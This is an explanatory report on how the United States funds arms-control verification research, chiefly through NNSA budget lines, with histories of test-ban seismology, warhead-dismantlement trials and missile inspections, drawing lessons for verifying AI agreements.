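# How the United States Funds Arms-Control Verification Research, and What That Suggests for AI

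## Who pays for arms-control verification research in the United States, and how much of it is for treaties?

Arms-control agreements limit or ban particular weapons, and governments sign them more readily when they can verify whether the other side is complying. Nuclear verification uses satellites, seismometers, radiation detectors, tamper-indicating seals, on-site inspectors, and analysts who compare the findings with what a government has declared. In the United States, the main funder of the work to invent, build and test this equipment is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semiautonomous agency inside the Department of Energy that also maintains the country's nuclear warheads.

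NNSA funds this research at national laboratories and groups of universities every year, whether or not a treaty is in force or under negotiation. This arrangement could be a model for AI verification, a newer field that studies how to check whether states or companies comply with agreed rules on developing or using AI. How good a model it is depends partly on what the money is for. Much of it funds ways to monitor foreign nuclear activity without anyone's agreement, rather than ways to check compliance with a treaty.

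### Monitoring, detection and verification

A uranium enrichment plant shows how the three terms differ. It raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 to a few percent for most power reactors and to around 90% for weapons. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed not to enrich above 3.67%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites worldwide, measured the enrichment level continuously, with no inspector present, using the On-Line Enrichment Monitor, an instrument NNSA had developed.

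Monitoring means collecting those readings. In verification, IAEA staff compare the readings with Iran's declarations and everything else they know, then judge whether Iran stayed within the limit. Detection means noticing a material or an activity, especially an undeclared one. For example, IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces in and around enrichment plants, and laboratories analyze the swipes for traces of uranium that do not fit the operator's account.

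A monitor on a declared pipe cannot detect a second plant somewhere else. Iraq had a safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA checks that a state does not divert its declared nuclear material to weapons, but outsiders discovered its undeclared weapons program only after the 1991 Gulf War. *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), an interim report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recounts the episode and treats monitoring, detection, and verification as one mission, "MDV". The mission includes cooperative work, such as IAEA inspections, and unilateral work, which a country does alone and without the other side's consent.

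Technology readiness levels (TRLs) rate how developed a technology is on a scale from 1 to 9, which NASA devised. At level 1 researchers have observed a basic principle, and at level 3 an experiment has shown that the idea can work. At level 4 the parts work together in a laboratory, at level 6 a prototype works in a realistic setting, and at level 7 it works in the setting where people will use it. At level 9 the finished system has worked successfully in operation. The enrichment monitor had a field trial at a Urenco enrichment plant in the Netherlands, which would put it near level 7 at the time. Its use in Iran put it at level 9. Costs tend to climb steeply along the scale, so a program can spend most of its money on a few high-TRL projects even when most of its projects are early-stage science.

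### The agencies, the laboratories and the universities

Two NNSA offices pay for most of the work discussed here. The Office of Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation Research and Development (DNN R&D, or NA-22) is the government's largest funder of MDV research, according to the National Academies. Most of its projects are early-stage. The Office of Nonproliferation and Arms Control (NPAC) develops later-stage tools, supports the IAEA and keeps people and equipment ready for inspections under future agreements. It also has duties largely unrelated to verification, such as reviewing export licenses and helping American reactor companies do business abroad.

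Three organizations outside NNSA also matter, mostly as users of the research. The State Department negotiates agreements and issues the government's formal findings on whether other countries comply. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Defense Department, has sent American inspectors abroad under arms-control treaties and escorted foreign inspectors at US sites. It also does its own research on countering weapons of mass destruction. The Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC) operates the worldwide sensor network the United States uses to watch for nuclear explosions.

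These three get their money through other bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* covers military research and development but not nuclear weapons programs, which are funded through separate legislation, and the State Department has its own spending bill. NNSA's totals therefore exclude whatever the State Department and the military spend on verification from their own budgets. They are the best available measure of the research effort, but an incomplete one.

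National laboratories such as Los Alamos, Sandia and Oak Ridge do most of the research. The government owns these laboratories, and contractors usually run them. DNN R&D also supports four university consortia, each led by one university, that do basic research with the laboratories.

### How Congress provides the money

The federal fiscal year begins on October 1 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so FY2027 began on October 1, 2026. Months beforehand, the president sends Congress a budget request, and the Department of Energy supplies a written justification for each program. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) explains that Congress then passes two acts. An annual defense authorization act approves programs and amounts, and an Energy and Water Development appropriations act provides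 the money, without which an authorized program has nothing to spend.

The appropriations act is often late. If it hasn't passed by the start of the fiscal year in October, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's rate and generally stops them from starting new projects. President Trump signed the FY2026 act on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The armed forces spent all of FY2025 under a continuing resolution, which the Senate Appropriations Committee called a first in US history.

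NNSA's nonproliferation programs have some protection against this. The administration's proposed appropriation language lets the money "remain available until expended", so a laboratory in the middle of a three-year experiment does not forfeit its unspent funds on September 30. However, Congress can count leftover money toward the next budget. In FY2026 it used $49.0 million of earlier balances to reach the total for the nonproliferation account.

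In practice, standing funding is money that Congress has to renew every year but is not obliged to. The administration plans on renewal and projects that DNN R&D funding will grow by 2% a year, from $835.4 million in FY2028 to $886.5 million in FY2031, but these projections do not bind Congress.

### The budget and its parts

The Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation account contains both offices. It is easy to confuse with DNN R&D, which is one program inside it. The figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

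| $ millions | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proliferation Detection | 305.7 | 300.0 | 296.2 |
| Nuclear Detonation Detection | 309.5 | 309.0 | 318.4 |
| Forensics R&D | 37.8 | 37.8 | 30.0 |
| Nonproliferation Stewardship Program | 124.9 | 162.0 | 174.4 |
| **DNN R&D, total** | **777.9** | **808.8** | **819.0** |
| Civil Nuclear Cooperation | 67.1 | 60.6 | 61.4 |
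| Securing the Industrial Supply Chain | 41.7 | 48.6 | 49.2 |
| Monitoring and Verification | 118.1 | 102.8 | 104.0 |
| **NPAC, total** | **227.0** | **212.0** | **214.5** |
| **Whole nonproliferation account** | **2,396.0** | **2,367.0** | **2,389.6** |

More than half of the $2.39 billion at the bottom pays for things other than research, including removing weapons-usable uranium from foreign reactors, replacing radioactive sources in hospitals, countering smuggling and preparing for nuclear emergencies. The $2.39 billion is also a small part of the $32.8 billion NNSA requested for FY2027, of which $27.4 billion is for warheads and 2.5% is for DNN R&D.

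Nuclear Detonation Detection is the largest item in the FY2027 request for DNN R&D, at 39%. It builds sensors for military satellites to detect nuclear explosions, and funds research on the seismic waves and radioactive traces from underground tests. Proliferation Detection, at 36%, looks for signs that a country is producing nuclear material or developing weapons, and supports three of the four university consortia. Forensics R&D, at under 4%, works out where seized material or bomb debris came from, and supports the fourth consortium. The remaining 21% goes to the Nonproliferation Stewardship Program, which maintains expertise and facilities at the laboratories.

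Only part of NPAC's new Monitoring and Verification budget line is for treaties. Until FY2026, the office reported its spending by subprogram, and Nuclear Verification, the subprogram that works on monitoring warheads and preparing for future agreements, had its own line. In the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification*, that line was $70.8 million for FY2025. The new, broader line is $118.1 million for the same year.

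The old export-control line now appears as Securing the Industrial Supply Chain, with exactly the same amount, so the difference probably comes from IAEA safeguards. If so, the new line combines all of Nuclear Verification with about half of the safeguards work. If the proportions have held, Nuclear Verification makes up about $62 million of the $104.0 million in the FY2027 request. The rest would go to safeguards tasks such as helping the IAEA establish what remains of Iran's nuclear program after the US military strikes.

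For FY2026, the administration proposed cutting the research office (DNN R&D) by 4%, to $746.7 million, but Congress provided $808.8 million. Congress gave NPAC $9 million less than the administration requested.

### What Congress has done with the FY2027 request

As of mid-November 2026, the $819.0 million for DNN R&D was still a request. The House Appropriations Committee had acted first, on May 20, with a bill that would give the whole nonproliferation account $2.08 billion, 13% below the request and 12% below the FY2026 level. The committee said the reductions would "reduce foreign long-term dependency on the United States", which suggests it was targeting programs that secure materials overseas. But the bill cuts many programs in the account, so the research office's funding could be cut too.

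In June the armed services committees of both chambers instead approved authorization bills with the full $2.39 billion. An authorization cannot make up for a smaller appropriation, so the House committee's lower appropriation figure was the greater threat to the programs.

The House was preparing to debate the appropriations bill on June 22 (Andres Picon, *House sets action on Energy-Water, other spending bills*, E&E News, 2026). Three weeks later, the Congressional Research Service still listed only committee action, and Senate appropriators had not produced a bill. Senators published a stopgap spending bill in early August (Picon, *Senate releases stopgap with disaster, environment funds*, 2026), and the House Appropriations Committee has announced that the House sent the president a bill averting an October shutdown. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its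 own Energy and Water bill on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year, and described the release as a step toward completing the year's appropriations.

The House committee's report encouraged NNSA to share the national laboratories' knowledge of tamper-resistant systems and hardware assurance (confidence that a chip is what it is supposed to be) with commercial makers of AI hardware, but did not specify an amount of funding for this.

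### What the money bought in FY2017–2020

Current budget tables give only a total for Proliferation Detection, so they don't show how much goes to arms control. The National Academies obtained a finer breakdown from NNSA for four earlier years, which combines DNN R&D's topics with two NPAC lines, safeguards and Nuclear Verification. The shares here are calculated from NNSA's dollar amounts.

| Topic | FY2017 ($ millions) | FY2020 ($ millions) | Change | Share of FY2020 total |
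|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Space-based detection | 132.3 | 170.3 | +29% | 31.4% |
| Monitoring and verification field-testing (test beds) | 61.0 | 91.3 | +50% | 16.8% |
| Nuclear weapons development and material production | 58.5 | 70.4 | +20% | 13.0% |
| International nuclear safeguards (NPAC) | 52.4 | 56.0 | +7% | 10.3% |
| Enabling capabilities (sensing, data science) | 33.7 | 38.0 | +13% | 7.0% |
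| Nuclear weapons and material security | 43.4 | 34.8 | −20% | 6.4% |
| Nuclear verification (NPAC) | 28.8 | 33.2 | +15% | 6.1% |
| Nonproliferation Stewardship Program | 0 | 22.5 | new | 4.1% |
| University program | 16.0 | 17.0 | +6% | 3.1% |
| Ground-based detection | 12.0 | 9.7 | −19% | 1.8% |
| **Total** | **438.0** | **543.1** | **+24%** | **100%** |

Satellite sensors accounted for 31% of the $543.1 million research budget in FY2020, ten times as much as the university program. Their share was so large because DNN R&D's work in this area is expensive and high-TRL (close to operational use), and it delivers finished instruments for the military to put into orbit. The satellite sensors, the test beds (sites where researchers try out monitoring methods on realistic processes or events) and the new stewardship program together accounted for 86% of the budget's growth over the four years.

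Little of this money went to arms control. The two budget lines closest to the subject are Nuclear Weapons and Material Security, in DNN R&D, and Nuclear Verification, in NPAC. Together they received $72.2 million in FY2017 and $68.0 million in FY2020, and their share of the total fell from 16.5% to 12.5%. The Academies' committee described both budgets as flat or decreasing, although Nuclear Verification rose by 15% over the whole period. All of that increase came in FY2018, and the line was flat afterward. DNN R&D told the committee that it had funded a smaller percentage of the proposals it received on arms-control technology than of proposals on other topics, so a shortage of ideas does not explain the low funding.

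Even 12.5% is an upper limit on what those two lines spent on arms-control research. NNSA says in a note to the figures that not all of the safeguards and Nuclear Verification money goes to technology development. Some of the Nuclear Verification budget pays for inspectors' exercises and training rather than research, and some of the work concerns chemical weapons. The DNN R&D line also covers other work, as the words "material security" in its title suggest. Its nearest counterpart in the current budget, Nuclear Weapons Monitoring and Counterterrorism, includes intercepting smuggled material and finding replacements for radioactive sources. Nobody has published the figures needed to estimate the actual share.

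This definition is arguably too narrow. Safeguards also verify a treaty, the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and including them raises the share to about 23%. Adding ground-based detection, which helps check limits on nuclear testing, raises it to nearly 25%. Adding the satellite sensors, which also have a test-treaty role, would raise it to 56%, but that seems too generous. The Department of Energy lists three missions for the sensors (warfighting, space control and monitoring test treaties), and the United States would presumably want to know about a nuclear explosion even without a treaty. The test beds are harder to classify, because the same site can serve a safeguards experiment and a project for the intelligence agencies.

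Funding for Nuclear Verification, one of the two arms-control lines, rose from $33.2 million in FY2020 to $70.8 million in FY2025. If the two figures are comparable, its share of a similarly defined total rose from 6% to about 8%. The other line is now included in the Proliferation Detection total and not reported separately, so nobody outside the government can update the 12.5% figure.

### "Irrespective of treaties or agreements"

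The administration does not present most of this research as treaty work. The Department of Energy's FY2027 request says Proliferation Detection is meant to provide independent American capabilities to monitor foreign nuclear weapons development "irrespective of treaties or agreements", and it describes DNN R&D as a whole in nearly the same words. The planned activities include tracking how foreign warheads move through assembly, transport, storage and dismantlement, "in support of warfighting, intelligence, and nonproliferation missions". That list of missions does not include arms control, although a treaty inspector would want the same information.

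The same language appeared in the Department of Energy's FY2026 request, written before New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. But in that request the department also used some phrases friendlier to arms control. It wrote that DNN R&D "supports strategic stability", that its space-based monitoring work supported the Outer Space Treaty, and that the explosion sensors served "treaty monitoring and military missions". The FY2027 request drops the first two statements and shortens the last phrase to "monitoring and military missions". These changes are limited evidence of a shift in priorities, because officials write budget justifications to please the administration of the day, the test-treaty mission still appears elsewhere in the same document, and the request for the satellite program went up.

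Arms control is more explicit in NPAC's part of the request. The office says it will stay ready for "potential arms control with Russia, China or others" and finish refurbishing a facility at the Pantex warhead plant in Texas, where experts can test and rehearse methods of monitoring warheads. But the money for this work must come from a budget line of $104.0 million, compared with $819.0 million for DNN R&D.

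The rest is still of some use for treaties. The National Academies point out that the same techniques recur across the whole mission. Radiation detection serves safeguards, test monitoring and arms control, and a researcher who studies seals may have both safeguards and warheads in mind. Funding for unilateral detection maintains those skills when no treaty is in prospect.

The two kinds of work still pose different engineering problems. A country can use a sensor in orbit to watch a rival without anyone's permission, but a device for an inspection has to satisfy both sides. Each will want to take it apart to make sure that it isn't rigged and doesn't reveal secrets, and researchers won't work on meeting that requirement unless someone funds it specifically.

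The $819.0 million budget funds research on nuclear monitoring and detection, mostly for the United States' own use, though treaty inspectors could also use some of it. It is therefore a mistake to call the whole budget verification funding. In the last detailed figures, at most an eighth of the combined spending went to the two budget lines closest to arms control, or about a quarter if safeguards and ground-based test detection are included.

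## Did the money come before the treaties?

The United States began paying for research on detecting underground nuclear tests in 1959, 37 years before the 1996 treaty that bans all nuclear tests. That gap is a weaker argument for funding verification research early than it looks, because negotiators had already been discussing a test ban for ten months when the research program began, and the gap grew so long because those talks failed.

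Across the kinds of research, funding usually came before a treaty that needed the results, but much less often before the talks.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

A nuclear explosion in the open air produces sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris that instruments can detect from far away. If the bomb is buried deeply enough to trap the debris, a distant country can detect only the seismic waves, and earthquakes produce those too. The first fully contained underground test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier shot in Nevada, took place in September 1957. When Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva the next summer to design a monitoring system, Rainier was the only underground nuclear test they had data on, as Richards and Zavales recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996).

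These scientists, known as the Conference of Experts, accepted only one way of telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the first wave to arrive should move the ground up at every station. An earthquake is a slip along a fault, which pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground should move down first. But background noise often hides the first movement, and a country could cheat by switching a few wires at its own stations to reverse the recording.

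The experts recommended a British design with 160 to 170 land stations, each with about ten seismometers. They expected it to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

Formal negotiations opened on October 31, 1958. In January 1959 the American delegation announced that new tests in Nevada showed the design was less capable than thought, reaching 90% only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like 5-kiloton explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation then calculated that decoupling, or exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity, could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300.

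### The Berkner panel and Project Vela

President Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, responded by appointing a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner. Its task, which came directly from the negotiations, was to find ways to improve the Geneva system without adding manned stations, whose number was already contentious with the Soviets. In March, the panel (Panel on Seismic Improvement, 1959) proposed putting 100 seismometers at each station instead of ten, and filling the gaps with unmanned stations. It also thought decoupling would weaken a signal by a factor of about ten, not 300.

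The panel's recommendations on basic research mattered more in the long run. Seismology in the United States had been getting about $0.7 million a year in national support. The panel outlined budgets of $18 million a year, about 25 times as much, plus $12 million a year for two years for experimental explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, the government appropriated and spent money on seismology at the recommended level.

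About five months before the main research program began, another panel, on detecting explosions at high altitude and in space, gave a reason for standing funding that did not depend on the talks. It wanted engineering work on a space detection system to continue and called the need "independent of any pending decisions on the status of the nuclear test program", according to a *Memorandum for Killian* (1959).

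The Defense Department started Project Vela on September 2, 1959, and assigned it to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, not adjusted for inflation. That money paid for large arrays of instruments and a worldwide network of about 125 standardized stations, most of them outside the United States, but not for Vela's satellites. ARPA's seismic research budgets from 1970 to 1987 total another $262 million.

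Vela produced useful results within three years. Better records cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. Seismometers in deep boreholes proved five to ten times as sensitive as those at the surface. With fewer ambiguous events to explain, the United States told the Geneva conference in August 1962 that it would accept fewer inspections than the 12 to 20 a year it had been asking for.

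Some experiments made verification look harder. In December 1961 the United States set off a 3-kiloton nuclear device in a New Mexico salt bed, at a depth of about 350 meters. Seismologists working from distant signals estimated its depth at 130 kilometers, deep enough to pass for an earthquake. They also misjudged its location by so much that the explosion fell outside the 200-square-kilometer area that a Soviet proposal would have opened to inspectors.

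The negotiators were also setting limits with a conversion formula that later proved wrong. In 1960 both sides were willing to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75. American experts related magnitude *m* to explosive yield *Y*, in kilotons, by

*m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*

which makes 4.75 equal to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave about 10 kilotons for a typical explosion in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where the rock transmits seismic waves better. The same magnitude limit would have been four times as strict for the Soviet Union as for the United States, and nobody at the table knew it.

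### Seven inspections or three

By the winter of 1962–63 the two governments disagreed over only a handful of inspections a year, but neither side closed the gap. In an exchange of letters, Kennedy asked for eight to ten and Khrushchev offered two or three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) gives the positions in early 1963 as seven and three. In Richards and Zavales's account, however, seven and three are the numbers of unmanned seismic stations under discussion, which was a separate dispute.

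The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed that August, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It had no verification provisions because each country expected to monitor the others with its own instruments. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

Daley uses the episode to illustrate an argument by Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification. In her view, instruments have measurable limits, but political actors decide whether verification is "adequate" by deciding how much of the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody had derived the seven or the three from seismology. Richards and Zavales add that Kennedy probably lacked the Senate votes for a comprehensive ban even if the two sides had agreed on a number.

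The best evidence for Gallagher's view comes from the years after 1963, when seismologists solved most of the identification problem. They compared an event's *m*b, the magnitude of the waves that travel through the Earth's interior, with its *M*s, the magnitude of the slower waves that spread along the surface. Explosions produce weak surface waves for their size. In a comparison of explosions and earthquakes in Nevada, the earthquakes' *M*s was about 0.8 units higher for the same *m*b. Magnitude scales are logarithmic, so the earthquakes' surface waves were about six times as large (10^0.8 ≈ 6.3).

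For events of magnitude 4.5 and above, seismologists could recognize about 90% as earthquakes because they were too deep or too far out at sea to be explosions. The surface-wave comparison identified the other 10%. The number of ambiguous events a year in the Soviet Union and China, which Romney had put at 100 to 500, turned out to be approximately zero. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. If technology had been the main obstacle, a comprehensive ban could have followed around 1970, but it took until 1996.

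The technology still mattered in 1963. Vela's data were a large part of the reason the American demand had fallen from 20 inspections a year to eight or ten. Opponents of a ban relied heavily on estimates that were wrong by a wide margin, and better ones would have weakened their case. The Soviets objected mainly to inspectors on their territory, and the surface-wave method would have removed most of the need for them. The method came too late for the 1963 talks, although specialists in quarry blasting had known for years that explosions and earthquakes produce different mixes of waves. With serious funding in the early 1950s, seismologists could plausibly have had it in time. Nobody can say whether the Senate would then have approved a comprehensive ban.

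### From the 1963 treaty to the comprehensive ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty helped keep the research going. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on four safeguards, including better American monitoring. The government also wanted to know what the Soviet Union was testing underground, whether or not a treaty existed. Richards and Zavales attribute the greatest improvements in capability to this practical work of monitoring foreign tests, rather than to preparation for negotiations. Vela's satellites served the treaty more directly. According to DARPA's *Vela*, the first pair was launched in 1963 with sensors for detecting nuclear explosions in the atmosphere.

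Funding was continuous but uneven, and it evidently did not rise and fall with the diplomacy. ARPA's seismic budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, then recovered to $18 million in 1982. Some of the early fall probably reflects the completion of the big arrays. The budget was lowest during a brief revival of talks on a comprehensive test ban in the late 1970s, and it recovered after those talks had lapsed.

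The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the first treaty to depend on seismology, came 15 years after Vela began. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, so seismologists had to estimate the size of an explosion as well as identify it. They spent much of the next 15 years learning to estimate size.

The clearest example of research that preceded negotiations is the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body of seismologists that began meeting in Geneva in 1976. Its members worked out how countries could pool seismic data and ran trials of a global network. They had been doing this work for 18 years when formal talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened in January 1994. Daley notes that the treaty's verification system incorporated concepts they had developed and tested. American research money also contributed, as a seismic computing center that ARPA had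 paid for evolved into the prototype of the treaty's international data center.

Planned funding for research on monitoring the CTBT fell for universities and other outside groups just after the treaty was signed. They had been receiving about $12 million a year, but the plan for FY1997, which began a week after the treaty opened for signature in 1996, was $8.8 million. The National Research Council called this a major decrease. It also reported that an earlier Air Force program for universities had such unstable funding that many leading seismologists chose not to take part. The Department of Energy's program was much larger, at $69.6 million, but $45.1 million of that was for satellite systems and only $0.2 million was for on-site inspection.

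The CTBT's monitoring stations are already operating, but inspectors cannot use its on-site provisions until the treaty enters into force. They could then take samples, including by drilling, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Researchers have moved on to studying tests with very small yields, which a country might conduct inside a steel vessel. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) describes a way for inspectors to estimate the yield from radioactive debris left in the vessel. This method also requires access to the site.

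### Real warheads and fake ones

Research on verifying the destruction of warheads is almost as old but has a very different history. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*, the Defense Department and the now-defunct Arms Control and Disarmament Agency set up Project Cloud Gap in 1963 to find out whether proposed disarmament measures would work in practice. The project's main experiment was Field Test 34, or FT-34.

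The test followed an American proposal. In September 1965 the United States offered to destroy nuclear weapons and transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from them to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union would do the same with 40,000. The Soviets had repeatedly rejected earlier versions of the idea. Cloud Gap was assigned to test the proposal that same year.

Between June and October 1967, inspectors followed 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes through four nuclear plants. Nearly all the inspectors were serving military officers with experience in nuclear weapons or chemistry. They worked in teams of two or four, and each team had one of four levels of access. Atomic Energy Commission specialists watched the inspections and counted every classified fact exposed. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) gives the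 results.

| What inspectors could do (each level adds to the one above) | Correct calls, all weapons | Fakes identified | Classified items exposed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Look at, measure and weigh the weapon | 48% | 3% | 34 |
| Look through access doors, use a Geiger counter | 68% | 40% | 41 |
| Use neutron counters and gamma-ray spectrometers | 75% | 53% | 60 |
| Examine X-ray plates | 80% | 62% | 112 |

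The rules partly explain the low scores for fakes. Inspectors had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for doubting it, so they correctly identified 85% to 95% of the real ones. But an inspector who called all 72 objects real would have scored 56%, higher than the teams with the least access. Larger teams did not do significantly better than smaller ones.

Inspectors did even worse in the laboratories that analyzed the recovered uranium and plutonium. Plant technicians secretly substituted material or tampered with equipment in 187 of 504 operations. The inspectors caught seven of these evasions, or 4%, and a final team of three professional laboratory scientists caught none. The seven detections resulted mostly from machine malfunctions or technicians' mistakes.

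After the field test, weapons specialists repeated the identification task on paper. They identified every weapon correctly when given the information that complete access to the disassembly would provide. The agency was left with two recommendations that no single inspection could satisfy, because a country should allow only a superficial look in a specially built facility to protect its secrets, while inspectors needed access to the entire process to be reasonably certain that the weapons were real.

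The Atomic Energy Commission's staff had doubted from the start that the test was worth doing. In *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), a memo written a month after the fieldwork ended, they pointed out that the proposal was meant to move uranium and plutonium out of weapons use. The government had already decided it was "immaterial" whether the destroyed weapons were real, provided the agreed amounts of material changed hands. This supports Gallagher's view, since officials had settled before the test began what needed verifying. But the technical problem remained, because checking the material instead of the weapons meant relying on laboratory analysis, where the inspectors had done worst. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that inspectors would need complete control of the laboratory.

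The conflict between proof and secrecy came up again in the Trilateral Initiative of 1996–2002, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for ways to put surplus weapons material under international inspection. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes its main achievement as a measuring system with an information barrier. The instruments measure the contents of a closed container, and the barrier hides the detailed readings, showing the inspector only whether the contents have certain agreed characteristics. The work covered only plutonium. It ended when political interest faded, with the parties still unsure how an inspector could know that the equipment gave true results.

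That last problem is still unsolved. The inspected country has a prime opportunity to rig the device when checking it for leaks, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024). Britain and Norway, a larger international partnership and the American laboratories have run projects or exercises on warhead verification since 2007.

Sixty-one years after Cloud Gap took on the problem, no treaty has required any of these methods. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) notes that US–Russian treaties dealt mainly with dismantling missiles and bombers. Mayhew and colleagues explain that the negotiators focused on these because they feared a surprise attack, and a warhead in storage can't be used in one. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons provides for verified elimination of warheads,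 but it leaves the methods to later negotiation, and no nuclear-armed country has joined it. In the 1990s, American monitors checked that Russia was diluting uranium from weapons into reactor fuel, but that arrangement didn't cover the dismantling of warheads.

### Inspecting missiles, and the 1991 report

With missile treaties, by contrast, the need came before the research. The Soviet Union had refused on-site inspections for decades, so American agencies saw little point in developing equipment for them. It then accepted inspections of military exercises in 1986 and of missiles in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987.

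*Verification Technologies* (1991), a report by Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, describes the rush to develop monitoring technology for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. INF talks began in 1980. Sandia National Laboratories started studying how to monitor the gates and perimeter of a missile factory in late 1983 and settled on a design only in late 1986. It then had three months to build a full-scale demonstration. The treaty banned the three-warhead SS-20 missile but allowed the single-warhead SS-25, and inspectors needed a neutron detector to help tell them apart. Sandia led a 12-month effort to finish the detector after the treaty was signed.

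The scramble worked, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, which credits the laboratories' existing expertise and modest earlier spending by the Department of Energy on longer-term research. This is some of the better evidence for standing funding. The laboratories had no inspection system ready, but they had people who could build one quickly. Their earlier work on nuclear tests and IAEA safeguards was an exception to the general neglect of cooperative monitoring.

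The same thing happened in the talks on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). The United States wanted to put tamper-proof tags on mobile missiles, but it wasn't ready to propose and demonstrate a particular tag until December 1989, well into the negotiations.

By 1990 the government was spending a good deal on verification. The Department of Energy spent about $130 million on cooperative verification, including $75 million on nuclear tests, and the Defense Nuclear Agency spent about $35 million. The Defense Nuclear Agency's budget then rose to $107 million in one year. Nearly all of this money went to agreements already signed or under negotiation. The administration admitted that the Defense Department's funding was inadequate for anything beyond near- and mid-term needs.

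Congress was willing to fund more verification research than the agencies requested. For FY1991, the Department of Energy requested 5% less for verification and control technology, and Congress authorized 18% more. Congress also authorized a program to demonstrate verifiable warhead dismantlement, which was not on the administration's negotiating agenda at the time, so in that case legislators pushed for research ahead of talks.

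### Before the talks, or during them

The second column of the table gives the date when the relevant talks began or, for warheads, the date of the American proposal. The dates for the satellites and the Group of Scientific Experts are when the work began, because separate funding figures are not available.

| Research | Talks or proposal | Research began | First treaty to use it | Gap, research to treaty | What it changed |
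|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Seismic detection of tests | 1958 | 1959 | 1974 | 15 years | Reduced US demands for inspections; later made an underground ban verifiable |
| Satellite detection of tests | 1958 | 1959 | 1963 | 4 years | Monitored the atmosphere and space without inspectors |
| Group of Scientific Experts | 1994 | 1976 | 1996 | 20 years | Tested the basis of the CTBT's monitoring network |
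| Monitoring of missile factories | 1980 | 1983 | 1987 | 4 years | Gave INF inspectors a system they could install |
| Warhead dismantlement | 1965 | 1965 | None | 61 years so far | Measured the conflict between proof and secrecy |

Only the Group of Scientific Experts clearly started before the negotiations it served, and even that group could build on 17 years of Vela research. In the other cases, a proposal or a negotiation prompted the research. The long gaps in the table come from failed or delayed diplomacy more than from foresight.

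When research begins during talks, researchers have the advantage of knowing what the negotiators need. Policymakers complained to the Office of Technology Assessment about laboratory proposals that were unusable or needlessly complicated. But research is slower than diplomacy. Vela had less than four years before the 1963 treaty, and its most important result came later. Programs seem to have worked best when they started in response to a specific negotiation and kept their funding when that negotiation collapsed.

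### Funding research with no talks in sight

The complaints of 1991 still applied in 2014. In January of that year the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published *Assessment of Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Technologies*, which concluded that the United States was not yet organized or fully equipped to monitor the spread of nuclear weapons. New START was still in force, but the board was looking ahead to a world with more nuclear-armed countries and smaller, harder-to-find programs.

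NNSA's 2022 arms control initiative is a rare case of the government deliberately starting work before any talks. In an online interview, Jill Hruby, then head of the agency, announced money for new ideas on monitoring warheads, a test bed where experts could compare them, and an effort to preserve expertise at the laboratories. She also said she expected no new agreements in the near term, according to Breaking Defense's *Amid geopolitical instability, NNSA looks to industry for new arms control verification*. "Arms control comes and goes," she said, but the country needed to keep a workforce that understood it. The budget line for nuclear verification roughly doubled between FY2020 and FY2025, though the published figures don't show how much of the increase went to the initiative.

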